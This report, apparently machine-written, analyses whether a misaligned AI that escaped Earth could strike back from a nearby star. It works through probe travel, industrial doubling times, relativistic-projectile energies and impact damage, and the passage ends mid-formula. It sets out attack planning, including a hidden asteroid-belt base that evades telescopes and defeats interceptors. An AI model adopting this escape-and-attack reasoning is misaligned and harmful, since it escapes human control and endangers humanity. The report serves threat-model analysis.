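# Could an escaped AI attack the Earth from another star?

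## The scenario and the physics it needs

An escaped AI is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, that has left the Earth on a spacecraft and is outside human control. Most work in AI safety concerns what a misaligned system could do on the Earth. A smaller and more scattered literature bears on what could happen if the system reached another star and built industry there. The system might then attack the Earth and the rest of the solar system with a projectile moving at close to the speed of light, a very large laser, or machines that travel back. Physics and engineering mostly determine whether such an attack is possible. The nearest literature on whether the system would have a strategic reason to attack deals with nuclear deterrence and imagined wars between alien civilisations.

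The scenario assumes that an AI has escaped, that humans still hold the Earth, and that the AI has matter and energy at its disposal somewhere else. If the AI had already taken the Earth, it would have no need to attack it from outside. Humans might still hold the Earth because defenders with their own AI systems beat the escaping one, or because it left before any fight began. A computer drifting between the stars could not hurt anyone without ore, ice and starlight, and machines to use them.

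The usual answer to that need is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that can mine local material and build copies of itself and other machines. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) reduces the requirements to a propulsion system that can send probes to nearby stars at about a hundredth of the speed of light, and an AI system that can replicate itself from the resources in most planetary systems. The probe in that paper is a collection of different robots and smaller craft that can replicate as a group, which is less far-fetched than a single machine that copies itself.

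No AI system in 2026 could build or launch such a thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) calls present programmes for mining and manufacturing in space only "early precursors" of industry that could extend itself off the Earth. In news reports from 2026, an AI "escape" means that a program got out of a sandbox, the closed computer environment where its developers were testing it.

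The gap between today's AI and the AI this scenario needs is partly qualitative. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that language models suit the human social world but are poorly suited to the physical world, because they have no senses or limbs through which to learn about it. Ellery also argues that self-replicating probes would need a capable AI to work at all, but that an AI that understands the physical world could compete with humanity for resources.

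### Three places to attack from

Distance largely determines what an attacker can do, because nothing travels faster than light. The speed of light, written c, is about 300,000 km per second. Light takes a little over eight minutes to travel the 150 million km from the Sun to the Earth, a distance called an astronomical unit (AU). Astronomers measure distances to the stars in light-years. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion km. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away.

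The speed limit applies to news as well as to weapons. An AI ten light-years away would see the Earth as it was ten years before, and a laser beam that it fired on the strength of that picture would need ten more years to arrive. The attacker's information is then twenty years old when the beam lands. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure for any base:

| Where the AI is | Distance from the Earth | Light takes | Age of the AI's picture when its beam arrives |
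|---|---|---|---|
| Outer solar system, near Neptune | about 30 AU | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| A nearby star | 10 light-years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

From the outer solar system an AI would have nearly current information, but human defenders could reach it there, since Voyager 2 got to Neptune in twelve years with the rockets of the 1970s. Sunlight at Neptune is some 900 times weaker than at the Earth, which would push the AI towards nuclear power or towards sites nearer the Sun and the defenders. The most obvious weapon at this range is an asteroid steered towards the Earth. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about using small solar system bodies as weapons, argues that asteroids would be a poor weapon for most states. They are slow,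 so an alert defender would see them coming. If anyone can steer an asteroid towards the Earth, others can probably steer it away, and the defender has the easier job because almost every course misses the Earth. These reasons apply to an AI only if the defenders have the telescopes to detect asteroids and the spacecraft to deflect them.

An AI in another galaxy has the opposite problem. It could use the energy of billions of stars, but its targets would have had millions of years to move. An AI at a nearby star falls between these cases. It would have a whole star's energy, it would be out of reach of any spacecraft humans have built, and its view of the Earth would be only a few decades old. An escaped AI would be in this position after a few centuries of travel, but hardly anyone has analysed this case directly.

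### Who has raised the question

The most direct statement of the worry is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*. Defensive AI means AI systems that protect people against hostile ones, and the case for needing it starts from a familiar asymmetry, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes as a "many-to-one" problem: the defender has to close every gap and the attacker needs only one. The LessWrong post applies this to space. Its argument has four conditions:

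1. Several parties have superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability), some of it offensive and some defensive. Nobody has carried out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop all rivals from building such systems.
2. The defensive AI does what its human controllers want, and those humans do not effectively colonise space.
3. An offensive AI escapes into space.
4. The escaped AI can gather enough resources there to build a decisively large weapon.

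If all four conditions hold, the post concludes, offence beats defence and humanity may go extinct. The second condition could hold because defensive AI would probably answer to companies, police forces, armies and governments, and settling other worlds may be outside their mandate or against their wishes. The post's two example weapons are a laser with a beam wider than the Earth and a meteorite big enough to cause extinction. It argues that AI systems confined to the Earth could not stop either attack or help anyone recover from it.

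The author draws from this what the post calls a minimum viable defence theorem. If gathering resources can bring a decisive advantage, successful defenders must gather enough to beat any weapon an enemy could make from the rest. In a parallel version about science, defenders must stay ahead of any weapons an enemy could get from discoveries the defenders have not made. The author sees both as possible reasons to pause AI development, carry out a pivotal act, or align defensive AI with people who intend to settle space.

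"Theorem" is a strong word for a piece that its author labels a quick draft of a few hours' thought. The difficulty is all in the fourth condition, because once one grants that the escaped AI can build a decisive weapon, the conclusion follows almost by definition. How much the defenders must gather depends on how much it takes to stop an attack compared with making one. If stopping it takes a hundredth as much, a hundredth of the attacker's resources may be enough, but the post gives no figures for this. It also sets no limit on where the unused resources are, so read literally, the rule would oblige defenders to match the weapons potential of every star that an enemy could reach. They could never do that from one planet, so the rule is workable only if distance weakens the attacker. The four conditions also don't include a motive, which is implied only by the word "offensive".

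A reader objected that large structures in space are fragile, especially a thin mirror or lens wide enough to focus a giant laser, and that an AI on the Earth could wreck one with a far cheaper projectile. The reader therefore expected the side on the Earth to have the advantage until the AI in space could draw on far more energy than the Earth can generate. The author tended to agree, and answered that the same argument would work for an AI further out that had gathered enough resources. That moves the base from the solar system to the stars but doesn't settle the question, because an AI further out must also send its weapons further, and neither writer worked out how the extra distance changes the odds.

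Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, does take distance seriously, but between galaxies rather than stars. He supposes that humans have filled their own galaxy with aligned AI while rogue AIs run loose in other galaxies, and asks how worried the humans should be. To answer this, he imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Both sides are Kardashev-3 civilisations, able to use the energy of an entire galaxy, and both have invented everything there is to invent. Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, finds such a war defence-dominant, meaning that stopping an attack takes far fewer resources than making it.

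The essay's set-up matters more here than its conclusion, because neither side in the escaped-AI scenario owns a galaxy and the two need not be equals. Near the end, Millidge turns to smaller wars and writes that between neighbouring solar systems offence and defence are "much more finely balanced". Beams work better at this range because their aim is years out of date instead of millions of years, and defenders have less warning of projectiles. He still gives the defence a small edge. This is the closest the essay comes to addressing an AI at a nearby star, but it is a few sentences of judgement without a worked case. It also assumes that the defender has spread out and prepared. Rob Wiblin, who retold Millidge's argument for the organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that humanity has done neither and lives on a single planet whose orbit anyone can predict billions of years ahead.

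The other main source is *MAD with aliens?* (2013), in which Korhonen asks whether an alien civilisation that discovered humanity would destroy it as a precaution, before it became a rival. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would strike first because the other could still strike back.) Korhonen thinks deterrence makes such an attack unlikely. He explicitly extends this argument to two inhabited star systems of common origin, such as a colony and its home world. The argument is therefore relevant to an AI that left the Earth and built industry elsewhere, which is a colony in that respect.

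Some of Korhonen's reasoning about alien attackers applies less well to an escaped AI. His aliens do not know whom they are dealing with. He compares them to a sixteenth-century invader who sees pleasure boats off a modern resort and decides that the locals are no match for a war galleon. An escaped AI would not make this mistake, at least at first, because it would have left with a good knowledge of human science, industry and weapons. It would lack news of everything since, but its information would be less out of date than the aliens'. Korhonen reckons that even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would lie about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its forces arrived. For an AI ten light-years away, the lag is about two decades. However, humans may well know that the AI exists and which way it went,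 while Korhonen's victims do not know about their attacker until it strikes.

### Speed, energy and the standard projectile

An object with mass can approach the speed of light and never reach it. Near that limit everyday formulas fail, and the size of the failure depends on a single number, the Lorentz factor. For an object with speed v it is

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At a tenth of the speed of light, or 0.1c, the Lorentz factor is 1.005, so close to one that it hardly matters. At 0.9c it is 2.29, and at 0.99c it is 7.1. The higher the factor, the slower a spacecraft's clock runs relative to clocks on Earth. A spacecraft at 0.9c takes 11.1 years to cover ten light-years by the Earth's calendar, but a clock on board records only 4.8 years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), another study of aliens, describes a vessel flying towards the Earth with a Lorentz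 factor of about 10,000. Its crew would see the 10,000 years from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes pass in less than a year.

An object's energy also depends on its Lorentz factor. Physicists measure energy in joules; lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. For explosions they use the megaton, the energy of a million tonnes of TNT, or 4.184 × 10¹⁵ joules. At speeds well below that of light, an object of mass m and speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². Ivliev uses this formula for a ten-kilogram seed probe at 0.01c and gets 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collector at the Earth's distance from the Sun. This is 11 kilotons, less than the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

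A craft's kinetic energy rises quickly with its speed and mass. Korhonen calculates that 1,000 kg at 0.1c carries about 107 megatons, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. He concludes that any spacecraft able to cross between stars in a reasonable time is itself a weapon of mass destruction. That is true of a heavy, fast craft, but an AI could leave the solar system on something much less destructive, such as Ivliev's small seed.

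Close to the speed of light, the correct formula for kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc². One kilogram at 0.9c has a kinetic energy of 1.16 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about 28 megatons, more than three times what ½mv² gives. A relativistic projectile is an object sent at such speeds to destroy its target by impact. Much of the literature calls it a "relativistic kill vehicle" (RKV), and Millidge's essay uses one at 0.9c as an example.

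This report uses one example throughout to compare flight times, damage, warning and defence. The standard projectile has a mass of 1,000 tonnes (a million kilograms) and flies at 0.9c from a launch site ten light-years away. In solid iron, it would be a cube about five metres on each side. The distance is plausible because several stars are closer, including Sirius at 8.6 light-years. The projectile reaches the Earth 11.1 years after launch. The AI's view of the Earth is already ten years old at launch, so the information behind the attack is 21 years out of date at impact, unless the projectile can look ahead and correct its own course.

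## How soon an escaped AI could strike back

The standard projectile needs 11.1 years to cover ten light-years, but an escaped AI has much to do before it can launch one. It has to fly to another star, brake, land a small factory, grow that factory into an industry, capture enough power and build a launcher. Counted from the day of the escape by the Earth's calendar, the time until the first impact is

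T = D/v(out) + B + D/v(back),

where D is the distance in light-years, v(out) and v(back) are the speeds of the two flights as fractions of c, and B is the number of years the AI spends building at its destination. With an outward flight at 0.1c and a century of building, a strike from ten light-years away comes after 100 + 100 + 11.1 years, or about 211. At 0.5c, with 20 years of building, it comes after about 51.

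The table adds two other cases. One uses the speed and building time of a probe that Freitas sketched for peaceful exploration in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). The other uses the 0.01c speed of Ivliev's small seed. In every case the projectile returns at 0.9c.

| Outward speed and building time | Years to a strike from 4.24 light-years | From 10 light-years | From 100 light-years |
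|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c, 20 years | 33 | 51 | 331 |
| 0.1c, 100 years | 147 | 211 | 1,211 |
| 0.12c, 500 years (Freitas) | 540 | 594 | 1,444 |
| 0.01c, 100 years | 529 | 1,111 | 10,211 |

The speed of the projectile hardly matters. Raising it from 0.9c to 0.99c saves one year over ten light-years. For near stars, most of the delay comes from building time, unless the outward flight is very slow. For distant stars, most of it comes from the outward flight.

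### Getting there and stopping

Voyager 1, which left the solar system at 17 km per second, would need about 75,000 years to travel the distance to Proxima Centauri. Lubin (2016), in *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight*, proposes a faster spacecraft that carries no engine. A square array of lasers ten kilometres on a side would push on the craft's reflecting sail with 50 to 70 gigawatts of power, comparable to the roughly 45 gigawatts the Space Shuttle developed at lift-off. The array would bring a chip-sized spacecraft on a one-metre sail to 26% of the speed of light in about ten minutes, and the craft would pass Alpha Centauri some 20 years later. Heavier loads would travel more slowly. A 100 kg load would reach about 1% of the speed of light, and a ten-tonne load about 0.3%, or a little over 1,000 km per second. Nobody has built such an array, and Lubin's plan starts with ground tests below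 a kilowatt.

An AI that wanted to leave this way would have to control the laser, though for a very small craft ten minutes might be enough. With no second laser at the destination to slow it down, it would also have to carry its own brakes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, calculate that to stop a payload of 30 grams from 0.5c, a probe needs a starting mass of 20 kg with a fusion rocket, or 31 tonnes with a fission rocket. From 0.8c, the fusion figure rises to 13.6 tonnes. From 0.99c, only an antimatter rocket keeps the mass practical, at 3.2 kg. The ratios stay the same for larger payloads, so stopping 500 tonnes from 0.5c by fusion would take a probe of about 340,000 tonnes. A rocket of this size would also be bright while it burned, so defenders could look for it. A magnetic sail, which brakes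 against the magnetic field at the destination, might be much lighter, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out of their calculation as too exotic.

Freitas's probe is slower but also needs a huge amount of fuel. It accelerates for four years to 0.12c, coasts for 43 years toward Barnard's star, about six light-years away, and brakes for another four. To deliver a payload of about 1,000 tonnes, it starts with a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel. Its builders would assemble and fuel it in orbit around Jupiter. An AI that could do that would already control a large industry in the solar system, so a small seed seems a likelier way to escape.

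### From a seed to an industry

A factory that cannot copy itself would be of little use to the AI when it arrives. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts an exercise in which a working group imagined using a 100-ton payload on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells, enough for 500 gigawatts. Without self-replication, the job would take 6,000 years. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), from a 1980 summer study, discusses a lunar factory that would expand itself before making other products.

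Freitas worked out a version for another star. His probe enters orbit around a giant planet and lowers a 443-tonne seed onto a moon about 100 km across. The seed carries nine kinds of robot, including miners, chemists and assemblers, and makes the rest on site. In 500 years it grows into a 346,000-tonne factory, which needs another 500 years to build one new probe. The seed's mass grows 1.3% a year, doubling about every 52 years, a rate Freitas calls modest for automated industry. Armstrong and Sandberg attribute the slowness largely to fuel. About 21 plants floating in the planet's atmosphere would have to run for the whole second 500 years to collect enough helium-3.

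An attacker that fires its projectile from a fixed launcher does not need the helium, but Freitas's factory has far too little power for the launch. The refineries, the only part of the factory that needs gigawatts to process ore, draw about 2.4 gigawatts in total. Launching the standard projectile takes more than a hundred million times as much power.

Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator weighs 30 grams. They base this figure on nature, where an acorn that can weigh a gram builds a tree that makes more acorns. They treat Freitas's seed, rounded to 500 tonnes, as the upper limit. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, assumes that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and automate any task they can perform. The 30 grams is therefore an estimate of what physics permits, and no one has a design for such a replicator.

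Present machines are far from both figures. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020), existing self-replicating hardware only assembles copies from ready-made parts. The paper proposes a probe of less than 100 kg, based on current and near-term technology, that could make about 70% of its own mass. The probe would bring its microchips from Earth, and controllers on Earth would do some of the navigating.

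An AI ten light-years from the nearest chip factory would need almost perfect "closure" to attack, meaning it could make nearly every part locally. Making 70% of each machine locally would be almost useless. If a fraction f of every new machine's mass has to come from stores brought from home, the industry can never weigh more than the stores divided by f. With f at 0.3, a cargo consisting only of chips could grow to 3.3 times its own mass, which is less than two doublings.

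Researchers disagree on how far off self-replicating industry is. Ellery argues that a lunar industry could reach full closure if it recycled all its chemicals, added some material from asteroids and preferred simple parts to sophisticated ones. *Self replicating probes in SETI* reports a way to 3D-print the circuits of a neural network from local materials, which would solve the problem of making chips, and calls self-replication technology "under development and imminent". Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, is much more cautious. He finds that a pilot plant making 100 tonnes a year could cut a settlement's deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but would still depend on imports. He thinks such pilots are credible within 10 to 20 years, and that broad industrial renewal off the Earth will take decades more. Turyshev is writing about a human settlement,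 where equipment must also keep people alive, but an AI would lack the same parts.

### Power for the launch

The standard projectile carries 1.16 × 10²³ joules. Suppose that the launcher works for one year and that only 1% of the energy it draws ends up in the projectile. It then draws about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is roughly 20,000 times humanity's present energy use and twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth, though only a billionth of the Sun's output. A seed that starts with one kilowatt, the power of a small electric heater, gets there in

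log₂(4 × 10¹⁷ / 10³) ≈ 48 doublings.

The building time is then 48 times the doubling time, whatever that is.

| Doubling time | Building time | Strike from 10 light-years, outward at 0.5c | Outward at 0.1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years | 35 years | 115 years |
| 1 year | 48 years | 79 years | 159 years |
| 10 years | 480 years | 511 years | 591 years |

The 20 years of building in the fast example therefore imply a doubling every five months, and the 100 years in the slow example a doubling every two years.

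The number of doublings does not change much with the assumptions. A 50% efficient launcher, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume, lowers it to about 43. A projectile ten times as heavy adds three or four. If the seed starts with the 412-megawatt power supply of Freitas's probe, about 30 are needed. The doubling time matters far more, and estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most concrete estimate. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that the economy would double about once a year with no new technology if robots and computers did all the work and all output were reinvested in growth. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to somewhat under two years, and doing without fossil fuels brings it closer to two. That agrees well with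 the slow example. But Binder's economy starts with all 402 industries working, while a seed would have to build them from its cargo in a place without air, rivers or roads. An AI might still beat his figure by inventing better methods, since he assumes no new technology.

Faster estimates rely on biology or on very light machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the robot population could double within months if its owners spent the returns on more robots. It also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double in less than 48 hours. At that rate, 48 doublings would take about three months, but no known machine can double nearly that fast.

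Armstrong and Sandberg model an industry that takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors. It starts with one square kilometre of panels and needs five years to turn rock into working collectors in orbit, yet it finishes in 31 years and 85 days. The collector area doubles about 55 times, or about once every seven months. The five-year delay slows growth so little because the collectors are half a millimetre thick and close to the Sun. By the paper's figures, one square metre gathers enough energy in five years to produce several hundred more square metres. Launching the standard projectile would need only about half of those doublings.

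Besides power, the launch would need a very large laser array and sail. A projectile that accelerates steadily to 0.9c over a year feels about twice the Earth's gravity and travels some 0.6 light-years, and the laser would have to stay focused on it the whole way. Lubin gives the distance at which a laser spot outgrows its sail as dD/2λ, where d is the width of the array, D the width of the sail and λ the wavelength. With light of one micrometre, an array 1,000 km wide and a sail 12 km wide would be just large enough. That array is a hundred times wider than the one in Lubin's proposal.

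The AI could instead store the energy and fire the projectile from an electromagnetic gun. Even if the gun accelerated the projectile at a million times the Earth's gravity, it would have to be 12 million km long, about thirty times the distance to the Moon. Either launcher would take time to build and align, and the 48 doublings don't include that time.

### What could stop the growth

Forty-eight doublings in a row are a lot to ask of any process. Wear is one obstacle. Turyshev describes a stock of equipment K by

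dK/dt = P − δK,

where P is the new equipment that comes into service each year and δ the share that wears out for good. In his reference case, retirement stretches a nine-year construction programme to about 13 years when 3,000 tonnes arrive each year. With 1,000 tonnes a year the programme never reaches its target. A factory that builds its own mass in ten years but wears out in nine does not grow at all.

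Copying errors are another obstacle. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that very careful copying takes more time and inspection machinery, while careless copying lets faults build up over the generations until the copies no longer work. It argues that probe designers will choose a level of accuracy that eventually fails, because they are mortal and want results in their lifetimes. This argument is weaker for an AI, which could wait, but it becomes somewhat stronger if the AI believes it is in a race with the Earth.

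A third limit applies to the fastest growth. A reader of *the industrial explosion*, a LessWrong essay, objects that a solar-powered factory has a minimum doubling time, because its panels must first collect the energy needed to build another factory. Today's solar panels take about a year on a sunny site to collect the energy used to make them. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would take about three days. Monthly doublings therefore depend on collectors that are more like foil mirrors near a star than today's solar panels.

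These limits make the table's 35-year case look like about the fastest possible strike, though none of them rules a strike out. A century or more seems a better central guess for a distance of ten light-years. A single missing component could also delay the strike indefinitely.

### A hidden base and a diverted asteroid

An AI that hid in the asteroid belt or the outer solar system would avoid the flight to another star and the flight back, and it could use an asteroid instead of a relativistic projectile. In *Don't Forget to Look Up*, Lubin and Cohen (2022) ask what humanity could do about an object ten kilometres across discovered six months before impact. In that time, an asteroid moving at 20 km per second covers 2.1 AU, and a less dense comet of the same size moving at 40 km per second covers 4.1 AU. Either impact would release about 65 million megatons of energy, roughly ten thousand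 times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

Lubin and Cohen propose breaking the object up with nuclear charges, early enough for the pieces to spread out and miss the Earth. If the charges go off 75 days before impact, the pieces need to fly apart at only about 1 metre per second, or 2 in the worst case. At one month, they need 5 metres per second. Lubin and Cohen assume that 2.3% of the explosive energy moves the pieces, so the comet would take 54 megatons and the asteroid 331. The warheads would weigh 13 and 83 tonnes, which the newest heavy rockets could carry. However, present thermonuclear warheads would not survive ramming into an asteroid at interception speed, so other charges would have to drill a path for them.

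The attacker can use the same arithmetic. A push of one metre per second moves an asteroid about 6,500 km in 75 days, a little more than the Earth's radius, and more than 300,000 km in ten years. For a ten-kilometre asteroid, that push takes only 7 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a base could deliver in a year from about two gigawatts at 1% efficiency. Starting from one kilowatt, the base would need 21 doublings instead of 48. With yearly doublings, a few years of travel and ten years of drift, the asteroid would arrive some 35 years after the escape. With monthly doublings, it would arrive after about 16 years.

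This works only for an asteroid that would pass close to the Earth anyway, and Lubin and Cohen know of no threat from anything so large in the foreseeable future. To bring one in from the main belt, the AI would have to change its speed by about 5 km per second. For a ten-kilometre asteroid, that would take 1.6 × 10²² joules, about a seventh of the energy of the standard projectile. The base would need some 45 doublings, so using an asteroid would save the time spent on interstellar flights but hardly any of the time spent building. The fall to the Earth would add a little over a year from the belt, or about thirty years from Neptune's distance.

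The base would also have to shed its waste heat for years without any telescope noticing. On the other hand, Lubin and Cohen consider an asteroid that does not react to interception. An AI could push a diverted asteroid back on course or shoot at the interceptors, and Lubin and Cohen's warning times are too short for a second attempt.

### Two industries growing at once

The Earth's economy would also grow while the AI travels and builds. Humanity already uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is 34 doublings ahead of a one-kilowatt seed and 14 doublings short of the 4 × 10¹⁷ watts needed for the launch. Binder remarks that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If both sides doubled their power every year, the Earth would pass the launch requirement before an AI flying at 0.5c reached a star ten light-years away.

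That comparison is too favorable to the Earth. No one could generate so much power on the planet's surface without overheating it, so most of the growth would have to take place in space. Humans would also want to consume some of the output, and Binder calculates that an economy which reinvests half of it doubles every 20 months. Governments might slow the machines down further, although he doubts that they could all agree to stop. Such a lead also lasts only as long as both sides keep growing. Once each has covered its star with collectors, the side whose star produces more power is stronger.

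Neither side could see what the other was doing in real time. In the fast example at ten light-years, the AI arrives in year 20, launches in year 40 and hits the Earth in year 51. When it launches, it sees the Earth as it was in year 30. Between year 30 and the impact, the Earth's industry grows about fourfold if it doubles every ten years, and about two-million-fold if it doubles every year. This growth affects whether the AI would gain by striking early.

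Astronomers on Earth would also see the base ten years late. In year 40, if their telescope could detect it at all, they would see it as it was in year 30, halfway through its doublings, with about 19 gigawatts of power, the output of some twenty large nuclear reactors. By year 40 the base would actually have 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, some twenty million times as much.

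## The energy and damage of a relativistic impact

A projectile at 0.9c has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², which is 1.29 times mc². That is more than a bomb of the same mass could release even if it turned all of its mass into energy, so the projectile needs no explosive.

The formula comes from adding up the work that a launcher does on the projectile. Near the speed of light a body's momentum is p = γmv. Force is the rate at which momentum changes, and work is force times distance, so the kinetic energy gained between rest and speed v is

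KE = ∫ v dp = γmv² − ∫ γmv dv = γmv² + mc²/γ − mc² = (γ − 1)mc².

The last step uses 1/γ² = 1 − v²/c². At low speeds the kinetic energy is close to ½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c²), so ½mv² is less than 1% too low at 0.1c, but the error grows quickly at higher speeds. Because v cannot exceed c, ½mv² would limit the energy of one kilogram to 10.7 megatons. The true energy passes that figure at about 0.75c and has no upper limit.

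| Speed | Lorentz factor | Joules per kg | Megatons per kg | Megatons per kg by ½mv² | Korhonen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.005 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 0.2c | 1.021 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.44 | 0.43 | – |
| 0.5c | 1.155 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.33 |
| 0.9c | 2.294 | 1.16 × 10¹⁷ | 28 | 8.7 | – |
| 0.99c | 7.089 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 131 | 10.5 | 130.8 |

Korhonen gives his energies in gigatons per 1,000 kg, which equals megatons per kilogram. He also lists 0.709 at 0.25c and 11 at 0.75c, where the formula gives 0.705 and 11.0, so his table agrees with this one to within about 1%. Travelling at 0.99c instead of 0.9c saves an attacker about a year over ten light-years but takes nearly five times the energy.

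*Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) gives the correct formula for impact energy but overstates the result about elevenfold for a 150-gram ball with a Lorentz factor of 2. The paper's figure is 36 megatons, but the formula gives 1.35 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 3.2 megatons. The likeliest explanation is a misplaced decimal point, because the paper's next example, a dust grain at a much higher Lorentz factor, is only about 12% too high, and the same error would put the ball at 3.6 megatons.

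### The standard projectile and Chicxulub

The standard projectile's energy of 1.16 × 10²³ joules equals about 28 million megatons. Korhonen puts the largest bomb ever exploded at 50 to 60 megatons and the world's nuclear stockpile at 6,500. The projectile would release about half a million times the energy of that bomb and some 4,300 times that of the stockpile. Most of this energy comes from its speed. Korhonen mentions that a probe like Daedalus, a fusion-powered starship that British engineers designed in the 1970s, would strike at 0.12c with an energy of 145,000 megatons. By the formula, such a probe would weigh about 930 tonnes, nearly as much as the standard projectile, but have only half a percent of its energy.

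The natural comparison is the asteroid or comet that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago and probably killed about three quarters of all species. Its energy is not well known. Collins, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *A steeply-inclined trajectory for the Chicxulub impact*, reproduced the crater's lopsided structure in simulations, one of which used a body 17 km across with a density of 2,630 kg per cubic metre and a speed of 12 km per second. That body would carry 4.9 × 10²³ joules, about four times as much as the standard projectile. Durand-Manterola and Cordero-Tercero (2014), in *Assessments of the energy, mass and size of the Chicxulub Impactor*, estimate between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ joules. Their upper figure is 500 times the energy of the standard projectile.

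Energy also predicts the death toll poorly, because much of the killing at Chicxulub depended on what the impact threw into the air. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* attributes the global cooling to soot from burning rocks at the impact site, which rose into the stratosphere. If so, the same asteroid might have caused no mass extinction had it landed elsewhere. Sulphur gases are also often blamed, but *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* estimates from the chemistry of the crater and its debris that the impact released 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, give or take 39 billion. That is about a fifth of what earlier models gave and implies a milder winter. Collins and colleagues find that the angle matters too, with a steep impact like Chicxulub, at 45 to 60 degrees to the ground, releasing more climate-changing gas for the asteroid's mass than a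 very shallow or nearly vertical one.

### Extinction, boiling oceans and a broken planet

According to Popular Science's *How Big Would A Meteorite Have To Be*, an impact above 100,000 megatons would be a worse catastrophe than any in human history. A 3.6-tonne projectile would reach that energy at 0.9c. The standard projectile has about 280 times that energy, so by this measure it would be a global disaster if its energy did as much harm as an asteroid's.

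Whether it would kill everyone is much less clear. In a research review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) finds scholars divided even over a ten-kilometre asteroid. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the risk of extinction would be high, though people might survive. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, thinks an asteroid of that size would leave safe places on Earth. As a reference for human extinction, he proposes a much larger asteroid, 100 km across and moving at 30 km per second, with an energy of 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules. It would dig a crater about 1,100 km wide and surround the planet with hot rock vapour at about a hundred times the present air pressure. Even then he calls extinction only highly probable, because people with enough warning could prepare.

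Baum (2018) warns that the threshold for a global catastrophe is deeply uncertain and may not be sharp. He suggests that policy treat any asteroid larger than 100 metres as a possible cause of global environmental harm. At 20 km per second, a typical speed for an asteroid, a rock of that size carries about 66 megatons of energy, as much as a 2.4 kg projectile at 0.9c. Baum sets a limit of one metre for a different danger, that a government might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and fire back. A small relativistic projectile could provoke the same mistaken retaliation.

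The next level up is the energy needed to boil the oceans. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) examines what could kill all life, including tardigrades, tiny animals that withstand extreme heat, cold and radiation. The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water, and heating all of it takes 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree, or 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules for a rise of 100 °C. Sloan and colleagues call this a lower bound because the heat would not spread evenly through the water. This energy would only bring the water to the boil. Turning it to steam takes much more, and Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, give 5 × 10²⁷ joules for vaporising the oceans.

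An asteroid would need far more energy than that, because most of an asteroid's energy goes into the ground. In Citron and Stewart's three-dimensional simulations, only 1 to 21% of the impact energy heated the atmosphere, which would then boil the sea. Earlier researchers had assumed that 25 to 50% went into boiling it. Extrapolating from bodies at least 1,500 km across, Citron and Stewart conclude that boiling off the oceans would take an impactor about 710 km wide, or 860 km if half the heat escaped to space. The 710 km impactor would carry 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules, about 25 times the energy in the steam. A projectile at 0.9c with the same losses would need a mass of about a billion tonnes. Its losses would differ, but nobody has calculated by how much.

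Sloan and colleagues note that evaporating part of the sea could start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps heat and the heat evaporates more water. This could reduce the energy needed to heat the oceans by a factor of about 100, to that of 48 standard projectiles. They add that the details of such an event are unknown, so the estimate is only a guess.

To unbind the planet, an attacker would have to throw all of its matter apart faster than gravity could pull it back together. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and escape velocity v(e), this takes

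U = 3GM²/5R = 0.3 × M × v(e)²,

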